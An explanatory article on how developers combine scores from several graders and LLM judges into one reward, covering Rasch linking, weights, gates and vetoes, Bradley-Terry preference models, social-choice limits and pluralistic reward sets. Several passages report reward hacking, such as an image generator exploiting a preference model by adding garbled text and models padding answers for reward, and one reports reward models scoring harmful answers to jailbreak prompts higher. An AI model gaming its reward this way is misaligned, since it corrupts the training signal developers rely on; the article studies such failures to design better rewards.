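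A single severity per model was too simple, though. When Sachdeva and Boudol allowed severity to vary by question, 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question needed a statistically significant correction. The models were more lenient about violence and genocide than their overall severity predicted, and more likely to apply the general label of hate speech. Reversing the order of the questions also made four of the nine models significantly less likely to give higher ratings. For GPT-OSS-120B, the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring ratings fell by nearly half. A developer should therefore link judges using the exact prompt they will grade with, and check whether each judge's severity stays the same across different kinds of response.

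Rasch linking doesn't help to choose between A and B. It could correct their factuality and clarity scores for severity, but A would still lead on one quality and B on the other. Entering factuality and clarity as two criteria in the same model wouldn't solve this, because the model assumes that both reflect a single underlying quality. Its δ parameter measures how hard it is to score well on a criterion, not how much users care about it. When every rater scores every response, the estimate of θ depends only on the raw total of the scores, so the model would treat one step of factuality as equal to one step of clarity, just as adding the raw scores would.

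### Weights, gates and vetoes

Sometimes the developer already knows enough about the trade-off to set it by hand:

total = w₁ × factuality + w₂ × clarity

The weights don't have to be exact. If the people who run a medical information service are sure that the whole factuality scale is worth more than 6.7 points of clarity, A wins whatever the exact rate is. A developer can score a set of real responses with the lowest and highest plausible weights. If nearly all the winners stay the same, preference comparisons would add little.

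Weights are less dependable in training. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correct maths answers at 1 and lowered the weight on short answers to 0.75 and then 0.5. On AIME, this changed the share of answers that were too long by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. The model learned to keep answers short first, almost regardless of the weight, because that was much easier than getting them right.

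A gate worked better. It pays out one reward only if another has reached a threshold:

length reward = 1 if the answer is short enough and correct, otherwise 0

With GDPO and this gate, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers that were too long rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A developer who puts correctness first would want this result, but others might not. Once the gate was in place, changing the weight on length also had a more predictable effect.

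*What Broke & Why* (2026) draws a similar lesson from one project's training logs. None of four GDPO variants beat a baseline that counted other rewards only when the response was correct. But one variant crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the logs are weak evidence against GDPO itself.

Gates suit hard limits, such as a ban on revealing personal data. For most other qualities, choosing a threshold implicitly makes a trade-off. Suppose a developer rejects responses below some level of factuality and picks the clearest of the rest. Only A passes at a threshold of 0.8, but if the threshold is 0.5, both responses pass and the developer picks B because it is clearer. A new version of an LLM judge can also change which responses pass.

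*Llama 2* (2023) describes an early large-scale example of such a rule. Meta scored each response from 0 to 1 with two separate reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It used the safety score if the prompt was likely to draw unsafe answers or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. It then converted the chosen score to log-odds and rescaled the results by their mean and spread, which made training more stable.

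Meta's rule never adds safety and helpfulness scores together, but it can still rank one response's safety score against another's helpfulness score. Suppose one response to an ordinary prompt has a safety score of 0.14, and another is safe but has a helpfulness score of 0.10. The rule uses those two scores, so the unsafe response ranks higher, and the rescaling keeps that order. To enforce a strict limit, a developer has to rank every response that fails it below every response that passes.

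A veto is a gate that can only reduce reward. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used one to stop an image generator from exploiting a preference model. The generator had learned to add garbled text to pictures and to turn requested illustrations into photographs. When an LLM judge found one of these faults, the veto lowered any above-average preference score to the average. It left below-average scores unchanged and added no reward for pictures without faults.

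The alternative was to add a reward for avoiding the faults. A second model compared each trained version's pictures with those from the untrained generator. The version trained with the veto won 63.5% of the time, and the version with the added reward won 52.6%. Ban and colleagues explain that an added reward gives the generator another target to exploit. A version trained without fault detection won 64.2% of the time, so the veto avoided the harm that the added reward did but didn't raise the overall win rate. Each result comes from a single training run.

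Their gates also depended on the prompt. A checklist penalised anything in the picture that the user hadn't asked for, which makes sense for a precise product image but much less for "a country road in an Impressionist style". The win rate rose from 60.5% to 64.2% when they applied the checklist only to prompts that users wanted followed literally.

### Requiring a response to be good on all counts

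Gates ignore how far a response is above the threshold, while a weighted sum lets a very high score on one quality make up for a very low score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose something in between. They convert each preference model's score r with a log-sigmoid transformation:

u = log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))))

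r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley-Terry probability that people would prefer the response to the reference, and Wang and colleagues count a response as good if people would. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the sum of the transformed scores is the log-probability that the response is good on all counts.

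Their example has two responses and two qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness:

| | Chance of being good on the first quality | Chance of being good on the second | Sum of log-odds | Chance of being good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced response | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Lopsided response | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

Adding the raw scores produces a tie, because the second response's near-certain success on one quality makes up for its weakness on the other. Adding the transformed scores gives the balanced response a higher total. The transformed scores also flatten out at the top, so a model in training gains little by raising an already high score. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to a raw score but only 0.009 to a transformed one.

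Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the two judgments of a given response are independent. A halo effect, in which a person's overall impression of a response influences both judgments, would make them correlated. If the same people who found the balanced response unhelpful also found it harmful, the chance that it is good on both counts would be 90%, not 81%.

The reference is necessary because a Bradley-Terry model determines scores only up to a constant for each prompt. When Wang and colleagues used zero as the reference for every prompt, training for helpfulness gave worse results than using the raw scores. For harmlessness, a natural reference is a refusal such as "I can't answer that." Helpfulness has no obvious standard, so they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the model before training and used an estimated percentile of the scores as the reference. When they trained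 for both qualities, they used the 75th percentile for helpfulness and the median for harmlessness. A lower reference is easier to beat, so training focuses more on the other quality, and choosing the references has much the same effect as choosing weights.

In the experiments, the transformed sum beat the best weighted sum of raw scores, both in training and in picking the best of many responses. But a response counted as a success if it scored above the original model's median on both qualities, which is almost exactly what the transformation is designed to achieve. The result therefore confirms that the formula works as intended, but not that users prefer a response that is good on both qualities to one that is excellent on one.

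The method still needs preference data, since its inputs are preference models. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on halves of two Anthropic datasets with 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. The method avoids the need for a further set of comparisons to weigh one quality against the other.

Graders that learn from separate labels of good and bad don't need a reference. Their scores give the probability that a response is good, so the developer can add the logarithms of the scores directly. Suppose 0.90 and 0.60 were the probabilities that users would find the facts in A and B acceptable. B would then rank above A only if a clarity score of 7 were more than 1.5 times as likely to be acceptable as a 5. The developer could check this by asking people to label single responses as acceptable or not. This works only if one unacceptable quality spoils the whole response.

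### When to stop and when to collect preferences

A developer doesn't need a preference model when the task has a right answer that can be checked, when the requirement is a hard limit, or when overlapping graders score a single quality. Most of the remaining cases are like A and B, where the qualities conflict and nobody knows the trade-off rate, so the developer needs evidence of what users would choose.

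| Case | Cheapest adequate method | What the developer must supply | Preference model needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response has a checkable right answer | Automatic check | A reliable check | No |
| The response must stay within a hard limit | Gate or veto | A threshold, tested again whenever the grader changes | No |
| Several graders score one quality and share some responses | Severity correction or Rasch linking | Shared responses that cover weak and strong work | No |
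| Several graders score one quality but share no responses | The same, after scoring a shared batch | A small batch of new scores | No |
| Several qualities matter, but the winners stay the same under all plausible weights | Hand-set weights | A range of weights that somebody can defend | No |
| A response must be acceptable on every quality | Sum of log-probabilities | Good/bad labels for each quality, or a preference model and a reference response for each | Only if there are no good/bad labels |
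| Qualities conflict and the winner depends on an unknown trade-off rate | None of the above | Users' choices between whole responses | Yes |
| Users care about something that no grader measures | None of the above | Users' choices between whole responses | Yes, or a new grader if somebody can name the missing quality |

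## The argument for using preferences as the common measure

When response A is more factual, response B is clearer and nobody knows how to weigh the two, a developer can look at what users choose. The argument for using their choices as the common measure has four steps:

1. Any combined score fixes a trade-off rate between factuality and clarity.
2. Nothing in the graders' own scores contains that rate.
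3. A user who chooses between A and B makes the trade.
4. A model of many such choices therefore expresses every grader's points in one unit, the log-odds of being preferred.

The first two steps are close to arithmetic. The other two depend on what users notice and how far they agree.

### The rate has to come from outside the scores

For a weighted sum, the first step is true by definition. In other formulas, the rate can vary between responses, but there is still a rate wherever a gain in clarity can make up for a loss in factuality. A developer who wants no rate can rank one response above another only when it is better on both counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, an overview of research on combining many people's rankings into one, calls this the Pareto dominance rule and notes that it often leaves options unranked, as it would A and B. Unranked pairs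 may be fine in a report on two systems, but a training algorithm needs a number for every response.

For the second step, suppose A and B are summaries of a medical trial, and both doctors and school pupils read them. The doctors might value going from the bottom to the top of the factuality scale as much as 20 points of clarity, and the pupils as much as 2. The graders' scores are the same for both groups of readers, so no calculation on those scores alone can give the right conversion rate between factuality and clarity for both groups.

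*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a similar result about errors. Suppose every LLM judge on a panel gives a long answer an extra point. Either the answer really is a point better or all the judges share a bias towards length, and their scores look the same in both cases. Averaging the judges' scores or measuring their disagreement can't distinguish these cases, so the developer needs outside evidence of quality.

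Afrin and Shihab also write that if equal steps in a judge's raw scores don't stand for equal differences in quality, converting the scores to ranks doesn't justify adding them up. To put judges on one scale, the developer has to learn a conversion against a common calibration target, for example by fitting a curve that never falls as the judge's score rises. This supports the claim that the common scale needs an outside reference, but they don't say it must be users' preferences. In their main test on real data, the target was whether the answer to a maths problem was correct.

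So preferences are not always needed. A hospital can decide that one invented dosage outweighs any gain in clarity, and an experienced editor can set a rate for a news summariser. Both rates come from outside the scores, and neither requires a survey of users. Preferences are needed when the developer wants the rate that users would apply and nobody can state it closely enough. Even an editor who hesitates between a rate of 5 and a rate of 8 will probably make a few comparisons, looking at real pairs and deciding which response should win.

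### Why ranks are not enough

If the developer tries to avoid the problem by counting each grader's ranking of the responses as a vote, the result ignores how far apart the scores are. With two graders, A and B tie, and they would still tie if A's factuality score were 0.61 instead of 0.90.

With more graders and more options, the votes can contradict each other. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example from HELM MMLU, a benchmark that tests language models on 57 academic and professional subjects and records several metrics for each. These are the results of three models in formal logic:

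| | Accuracy (higher is better) | Time in seconds (lower is better) | Length in bytes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so a majority vote has no winner. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. They were searching for cycles, so the figure doesn't mean a typical set of three models has one.

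Averaging the ranks always produces an order, but adding another option can change that order, as with A and B. In world history, Claude 3 Opus had a better average rank than GPT-3.5 until Gordienko and colleagues added Llama 2 to the list. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models already there, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, and adding it put GPT-3.5 ahead. They found such reversals in 44 subjects.

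The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule avoids all such problems. With three or more options, no rule can always turn voters' rankings into a consistent overall order while also respecting unanimous preferences, comparing two options only by how the voters rank those two, and not letting one voter decide everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theorem also applies to one decision maker with several criteria, which is the position of a developer with several graders.

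Majority voting gives a consistent order if the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it. Gordienko and colleagues found that this condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tried. But a majority vote still gives accuracy and answer length equal weight, whether or not users value them equally. The developer could instead use more information than ranks contain, such as the sizes of the differences between scores, but would then need a trade-off rate again.

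### What a choice reveals

If a user prefers A to B, the whole factuality scale must be worth more to that user than the break-even rate of about 6.7 points of clarity. Suppose the same user turns down another response that is 0.30 more factual in favour of one that is 3 points clearer. The scale must then be worth less than 10 points. Two choices have narrowed the rate to between 6.7 and 10, and the user never had to name a number. (This assumes that the user has one fixed rate and chooses without mistakes.)

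Lambert doubts that people have such stable rates. The usual justification for summarising preferences in one number is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s, which applies to people whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions. Lambert thinks essentially none of these conditions hold for the people who label AI responses. Their preferences drift during the work, depend on context and on the wording of the question, and can be circular when the options are complicated, so that someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

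The wording of the question matters a lot in practice. A user may choose summary B when asked which they would rather read, but summary A when asked which they would rely on. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained preference models on an Anthropic dataset in which raters had picked the more helpful response in one half and the more harmless response in the other. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an AI system into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on the harmlessness half. The two halves also contain different conversations, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap. Still, a fitted rate applies only to the question the raters answered, so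 a developer should choose that question with care.

Circular preferences are less of a threat because the developer can detect them by comparing the model's predictions with the users' choices. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70% of choices, a Bradley-Terry model will give all three the same score and predict 50% for every pair. A few such cycles do little harm, but if they are common, no single scale describes what these users want.

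Errors that users don't notice are a more serious problem. Suppose a reader would value the whole factuality scale at 12 points of clarity. A's lead of 0.30 is then worth 3.6 points, and the reader should prefer A. But the reader doesn't recognise B's worst error, an invented trial result. If A's lead looks like 0.15, it seems to be worth only 1.8 points, and the reader chooses B. A model fitted to many such choices would undervalue factuality, even if the factuality grader had caught every error. Safety is harder still to value this way because the harm may fall on someone other than the user, so a fitted model may give an accurate safety judge very little weight.

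One remedy is to inform the raters by showing them the fact-checker's findings, giving them time to check, or hiring experts. Their choices then reflect what users would want if they knew about the errors, which is probably what the developer is after, but each comparison costs more. The other remedy is to leave graders like the fact-checker out of the trade-off and use them as pass/fail checks. Someone then has to set the passing threshold, which can't be derived from users' choices.

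### From choices to one unit

The simplest model for the fourth step takes the graders' scores as inputs:

log-odds of preferring A to B = b₁ × (A's lead in factuality) + b₂ × (A's lead in clarity)

Suppose the choices give b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 0.5. The log-odds of preferring A are then 4 × 0.30 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.2, so about 55% of users should choose A. The whole factuality scale is worth 4 / 0.5 = 8 points of clarity.

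Unlike the raw totals, this result doesn't depend on the graders' units. If the clarity grader switched to a scale ten times as long, b₂ would fall to 0.05 and the prediction would stay at 55%. The formula assumes that each point is worth the same everywhere on a grader's scale. A developer can relax this assumption by fitting a curve for each grader.

A possible objection is that comparisons discard information, since they don't record how close the choice was. Wang and Shah (2018) proved in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that scores can carry information beyond their order, even when people use rating scales very differently. Many researchers have accepted losing that information because they believed only the order meant anything.

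In their simplest case, two reviewers score one paper each, and chance decides who gets which. Each reviewer would give the better paper a higher score than the worse one, but their scales can differ in any other way. Neither reviewer has ranked the two papers, so a method that uses only rankings can do no better than guess. Wang and Shah's method picks the paper with the higher score with probability

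(1 + w) / 2, where w = gap / (1 + gap)

and the gap is the difference between the two scores. Suppose the papers' true values are 0.8 and 0.3, one reviewer reports the true value and the other adds 1. If the generous reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3, the gap is 1.5, and the method picks the better paper 80% of the time. If the generous reviewer gets the worse paper, the scores are 0.8 and 1.3, and the method picks the better paper only 33% of the time. On average it is right about 57% of the time, whereas always picking the higher score would be right 50% of the time. The method gains because the gap is smaller when the higher score is misleading.

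Wang and Shah proved that their method beats guessing whatever the two scales are, and that no method without a random element can guarantee this. The advantage is modest. In a simulation with one biased reviewer, the best version made about 9% fewer errors than guessing. They limit their claim to careful reviewing, because hurried crowdworkers may give scores that don't match their own rankings.

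The theorem is about pooling scores. It assumes that each paper has one true value and that both reviewers' scores rise with it, so a developer can't use it to decide how much clarity a gain in factuality is worth. But it is a good reason to keep the graders' scores as numbers, as in the formula above, which reduces only the user's judgement to a choice.

Training a model on the graders' own pooled picks from each pair of responses, instead of users' picks, gives each grader's picks equal say, as a majority vote does, but also carries over the graders' biases. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that learns over K rounds from several sources of comparisons. Each source's preference probabilities can differ from the ideal ones by a total of up to ω over all the rounds. Adding sources reduces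 random error but can't remove the loss due to ω. In the worst case, a method that treats the sources as unbiased has a loss that grows like ω√K, while the paper's method keeps the part of the loss due to ω proportional to ω. A typical system may do much better than these worst-case results.

### When users disagree

So far the formula has had one rate, but the doctors and the pupils have two. Developers who pool choices from different people are holding a kind of vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule, if every pair of responses comes up equally often and the model is free to give each response any score. Here a response's Borda count is the average share of choices it wins against the others.

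Suppose 60% of users are doctors and 40% are pupils, and a third response, C, scores 0.55 for factuality and 6 for clarity, which is worse than B on both. With the rates given earlier, the doctors rank the responses A, B, C and the pupils rank them B, C, A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
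| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has the highest average and gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that about 58% of users will choose B over A, but 60% choose A. Without C in the data, the model would have ranked A first. So a preference model can have the same weakness as average ranks, where a response nobody would pick first changes the order of the other two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that the comparison with elections is imperfect, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write endless responses and changes as the data comes in. Most pairs in real datasets are also never compared, so the theorem describes a tendency more than an exact result.

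Pooled choices also don't measure how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. If 80% of its users come from high-income families, most will prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Leaving it out saves the majority a little reading, while the others may lose their chance of affording college, yet each choice counts the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit to users from comparisons alone, however many there are. The ranking from pooled choices does match the average benefit if people's deviations from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every response. The researchers also warn that counting strong feelings more heavily would give the most power to the people with the most extreme preferences.

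A log-odds of 0.2 could therefore mean either that every user slightly prefers A, or that 55% of users strongly prefer A and 45% strongly prefer B.

One reply is to fit several reward functions instead of one. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call a weighted set of reward functions pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the functions that score the first response higher have a total weight equal to the share of people who prefer it. In the example, giving a weight of 0.6 to a function that ranks A, B, C and 0.4 to one that ranks B, C, A reproduces every percentage in the table, which no single set of Bradley-Terry scores can do.

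Halpern and colleagues proved that a set doesn't have to be large, because the number of functions needed to bring the average squared error down to ε is at most proportional to 1/ε. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, so they add functions one at a time, training each new one on the errors that remain. On four datasets, two to four functions predicted the split of votes better than the best possible single function could. That is a weak benchmark, because the single function had to predict a unanimous vote for every pair. The experiment doesn't show that the sets beat a Bradley-Terry model, which predicts percentages.

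The method needs several raters for each comparison, and the datasets averaged between 3.5 and 10. It also can't identify the doctors and the pupils, because many different mixtures of people would produce the same percentages. Most importantly, it gives each response several scores instead of one on a single scale, so the developer must decide whether to show users a range of answers, let them pick a viewpoint, or choose one at random in proportion to the weights.

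Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest another approach, in which the model predicts a range of scores for each response and the developer uses a value near the bottom of the range. This penalises responses that some raters would strongly dislike. The developer has to decide whether to be this cautious, because the comparisons don't determine it. On the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, a standard preference model scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 13.4% for one version of the cautious model. On ordinary prompts, that version picked the more helpful response 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

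### What survives of the argument

A developer combining scores for different qualities needs users' choices when the qualities conflict, the winner depends on the rate at which one is traded for another, and that rate has to be the users' own. If the developer only wants to choose between two finished systems, users can compare them directly and the developer can count the votes, without a preference model. A preference model becomes necessary when there are too many responses for people to compare, as in training. It is sufficient if users can see the differences that matter and either agree on the rate or disagree in ways the developer is content to average. It is unsuitable for errors that users miss, harm to other people, and hard limits.

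Pooling graders' scores of one quality doesn't require a preference model if the graders can score some of the same responses. If they can't, for instance because a developer has retired one of them, a preference model can be enough. Users can compare responses that the old grader scored with responses to the same prompts that the new grader scored, and their choices link the two scales. But this works only if users' preferences follow the quality being scored. For factuality they often won't, and the converted score would then measure how much users like a response instead of how accurate it is.

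## Fitting the preference model and checking the common scale

The simplest preference model for this purpose is a logistic regression with one weight for each grader. It needs only the graders' scores and a record of which responses users chose, and a laptop can fit it in seconds. More complex models may predict users' choices better, and a developer who fits the simple one first can measure how much better.

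### A regression on score differences

The procedure has four steps:

1. Show users pairs of responses to the same prompt, in random order, and record which response they choose.
2. Score both responses with every grader, using the version and prompt that will be in use later.
3. For each grader, subtract the second response's score from the first's.
4. Fit a logistic regression without an intercept, where the outcome is 1 if the user chose the first response and 0 if not.

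The log-odds of a choice are again a weighted sum of the differences between the two responses' factuality and clarity scores, and the program finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Taking differences removes each grader's offset, because a strict grader is equally strict with both responses. If different graders scored the two responses, their offsets don't cancel, and the developer has to link the graders first.

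An intercept is a constant added to the log-odds. Without one, the model predicts 50% for two responses with equal scores, whichever comes first. Fitting the model once with an intercept is still a useful check on the data. An intercept of 0.2 would mean that users pick the first of two responses with equal scores 55% of the time.

Suppose the developer collects choices for two kinds of pair:

| Difference between the responses | Users who prefer the better one | Log-odds | Weight |
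|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 more factuality, equal clarity | 86% | 1.8 | 1.8 / 0.3 = 6 |
| 2 points more clarity, equal factuality | 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 / 2 = 0.5 |

Response A scores 0.3 higher than B on factuality and 2 points lower on clarity. The log-odds of preferring A are therefore 6 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.8, so about 69% of users should choose A. (The earlier example gave 55% because it assumed a factuality weight of 4.) The whole factuality scale is worth 6 / 0.5 = 12 points of clarity, well above the break-even rate of 6.7.

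The weights also give each response a score, 7.9 for A and 7.1 for B. Like other Bradley-Terry scores, these can be compared only between responses to the same prompt.

The standard error of a log-odds estimated from n choices is

1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

With 400 comparisons of each kind, the standard errors are 0.144 for the factuality pairs and 0.113 for the clarity pairs. The prediction for A and B is the difference between the two log-odds, so its standard error is √(0.144² + 0.113²) = 0.183. The 95% interval runs from about 0.44 to 1.16 in log-odds, which means 61% to 76% of users prefer A. The interval for the trade-off rate is roughly 9 to 16 points of clarity. The developer can be confident that most users prefer A, but not about the size of the majority. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many comparisons.

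This calculation treats the choices as independent. If 20 people each made 20 choices of each kind, the tastes of those 20 people would affect the result, and the true interval would be wider. To allow for this, the developer can refit the model many times, each time randomly sampling people rather than single choices and including all of each sampled person's choices, and see how much the weights vary.

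### Pairs on which the graders disagree

Many pairs contain almost no information about the trade-off rate. Suppose every comparison in a dataset is between two responses where one leads by 0.3 on factuality and also by 2 points on clarity, and 94% of users choose the leader. Very different weights fit this result equally well:

| Factuality weight | Clarity weight | Clarity points per whole factuality scale | Prediction when one response leads on both | Prediction for A over B |
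|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 94% | 17% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 12 | 94% | 69% |
| 8 | 0.2 | 40 | 94% | 88% |

More comparisons of this kind wouldn't help, because they only determine the sum of the two effects. When the graders disagree, the user must trade one quality for the other, and the choice shows which was worth more. Such choices are also usually closer to even, so each one is more informative. The information in a choice is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at 69% and 0.05 at 94%.

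The conflicts should vary in size. If every pair had the same leads as A and B, the developer would learn that A wins 69% of the time, but not how often it wins when the clarity gap is 3 points instead of 2. Pairs that differ on only one quality, like the two kinds in the first table, determine both weights only if the two effects add together as they do in the formula. A developer can test this by showing users some real conflicts. If only half of 200 users chose A, the difference from the predicted 69% would be too large to be chance. One possible explanation is that users stop noticing accuracy when a text is hard to follow.

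The developer can find conflicts without taking users' time by running the graders on a large set of responses and picking the pairs that the graders rank differently. The developer should still draw some pairs at random from ordinary use, or the checks below will measure the model's performance only on unusually hard cases.

Regression also handles overlapping graders, which normalisation can't do. If two LLM judges both reward elegant prose, the regression splits the weight for it between them instead of counting it twice. But the data barely determine the split, so one judge might get a weight of 0.9 and the other −0.4. A penalty on large weights, available in any statistics package, keeps the individual weights reasonable.

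### Curves and small networks

Giving each grader a single weight makes every point on its scale worth the same. Users might care a lot when clarity rises from 2 to 4 but hardly notice when it rises from 8 to 10. An additive model allows for this by replacing each weight with a smooth curve. A small neural network can also let the value of clarity depend on how factual the response is.

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, tried both designs. They had ten LLM judges score 2,000 responses from the public dataset UltraFeedback, each for one quality, such as truthfulness, conciseness or harmlessness. The models then had to predict an overall preference score for each response. R² is the share of the variation in those scores that a model explains:

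| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.578 |
| Additive model | 0.575 |
| Linear baseline | 0.544 |
| Average of the ten judges, rescaled | 0.498 |
| Best single judge, rescaled | 0.353 |

The network was barely better than the additive model, which is much easier to inspect. Even the linear baseline achieved more than half of the network's improvement over the average. Sprejer and colleagues describe this baseline as learning only an offset and a unit for the average or for a single judge's score. Much of the benefit of fitting may therefore have come from converting the scores to the right units.

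The preference scores came from a language model, not from human comparisons. The model played 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a CEO, and scored each response as one of them, picked at random. The experiment is therefore evidence about which formulas can recover a preference from judges' scores, but not about what people prefer. Language models also produced the judges' scores, so habits the models share could make the fit look better than it would with people. The researchers acknowledge this circularity.

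Disagreement between the personas limited the results more than the choice of formula did. The additive model's R² rose from 0.575 to 0.695 when the target was the average score of all 14 personas. For single personas, R² ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student.

The team also distorted the judges' scores without changing their order, for example by making judges harsher, more generous or less likely to use extreme scores. The R² of the simple average fell by up to 40%, while the fitted models, especially the additive one, stayed fairly stable. The researchers attribute this to the fitted models learning a separate conversion for each judge. That works only if the training data include the distorted scores, so the result doesn't show that a model can handle a judge that changes after the model is fitted.

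The harmlessness judge contributed very little to the predictions. Faustino, a member of the team, describes an earlier version of the experiment in which his colleague Fernando Avalos plotted each judge's effect. The predicted preference rose steadily with the scores for relevance, reasoning and style, but the curves for harmlessness, privacy and bias were flat or wavy. The harmlessness judge may have had little effect because few of the responses were harmful, and scores that are nearly all the same can't explain differences in preference. Whatever the cause, training a model with this formula would do almost nothing to discourage harm, so harmlessness is better handled with a gate outside the regression.

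### Weights that depend on the prompt

Users may want different trade-offs for different requests. Safety matters much more in a question about mixing medicines than in one about long division. A developer can fit separate weights for a few broad topics, or train a network to set the weights for each prompt.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took the second route in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, with a reward model called ArmoRM. They started from a Bradley-Terry reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 8B and added a layer that predicts ratings for 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network then weights each attribute based on the prompt. The weights can't be negative and sum to 1.

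They trained the gating network on comparisons, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss and one additional number, β, which multiplies the total score. β is needed to represent how consistently people choose, because weights that sum to 1 can represent only the trade-off rate. In the running example, weights of 6 and 0.5 would become 0.92 and 0.08, with a β of 6.5, and the prediction for A and B would still be 69%.

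Most of the 19 ratings were higher for longer responses, so any total with positive weights would have favoured length. ArmoRM therefore corrects each rating before adding:

corrected rating = rating − λ × verbosity rating

The developers chose a λ for each attribute so that the corrected rating was uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset. This stops a model in training from earning reward by padding its answers, but it also removes any credit that longer answers deserve for being more complete. The right correction depends on how much users value the extra detail, which the correlation doesn't measure.

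On RewardBench, a test in which reward models pick the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it started from and 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. Most of the improvement over the Bradley-Terry model came from harder conversations and reasoning, and ArmoRM did slightly worse on easy conversations. The comparison doesn't include a version with fixed weights, so it isn't clear how much the prompt-dependent weights contributed. These models are now old, but the design is still a natural next step when a single set of weights fails on some topics.

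OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, a 2024 method for safety training, adds weighted rule scores to the score from an existing reward model. To apply the rules, a language model checks whether a response has features such as a refusal or a lecture to the user. OpenAI fitted the weights so that the total score would rank responses in the order its safety policy required. The weights are therefore in the reward model's units, but they reflect how large an adjustment is needed to enforce the policy, not how much users dislike lectures.

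### Editing scores to match choices

Sometimes a developer wants to keep the individual scores, for example to train a model that rates one response at a time, but the scores contradict the comparisons. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *TrustRoboReward* when they had GPT-5-mini rate robot videos from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. In 20.15% of the pairs with both kinds of label, the video that won the comparison had the lower rating.

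Their correction, called POISE, keeps the order given by the comparisons and changes the ratings as little as possible to fit it. It uses isotonic regression, which finds the closest set of numbers that never decreases along a given order. In the paper's example, the comparisons rank four videos from worst to best, and their ratings in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5.

| Video, from worst to best | Original rating | After averaging | After rounding |
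|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| First | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Third | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Only the middle two ratings are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average and then rounds to whole numbers. The ratings no longer contradict any comparison, but the middle two videos are tied even though one of them won.

This removed every reversal from the training data, as the method guarantees, but the effect on the trained model was smaller. For a model with 4 billion parameters, ratings and comparisons agreed on 71.90% of test pairs, up from 64.81% with the unedited labels, while the overall test score rose only from 77.09 to 77.96. The corrected version also had a stage of reinforcement learning on the edited ratings. Without that stage, agreement was 67.08% and the overall score was 76.59, slightly below the 77.09 with unedited labels.

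POISE needs comparisons that form a consistent order. The groups had at most three videos, so fewer than 1% contained a cycle, and experts relabelled those. Larger groups would probably contain more cycles. Wang and colleagues prove that the averaging step never moves the ratings further from the true ones overall, provided the comparisons match the true order. If the comparisons are wrong, the method can overwrite correct ratings. POISE also doesn't produce a common unit, because it uses only the order of the videos, not how often one beats another.

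### Accuracy and calibration

The developer should set aside whole prompts for testing the fitted model, because two comparisons that share a prompt are too similar for one to test the other. Setting aside some users as well shows whether the weights hold for new people.

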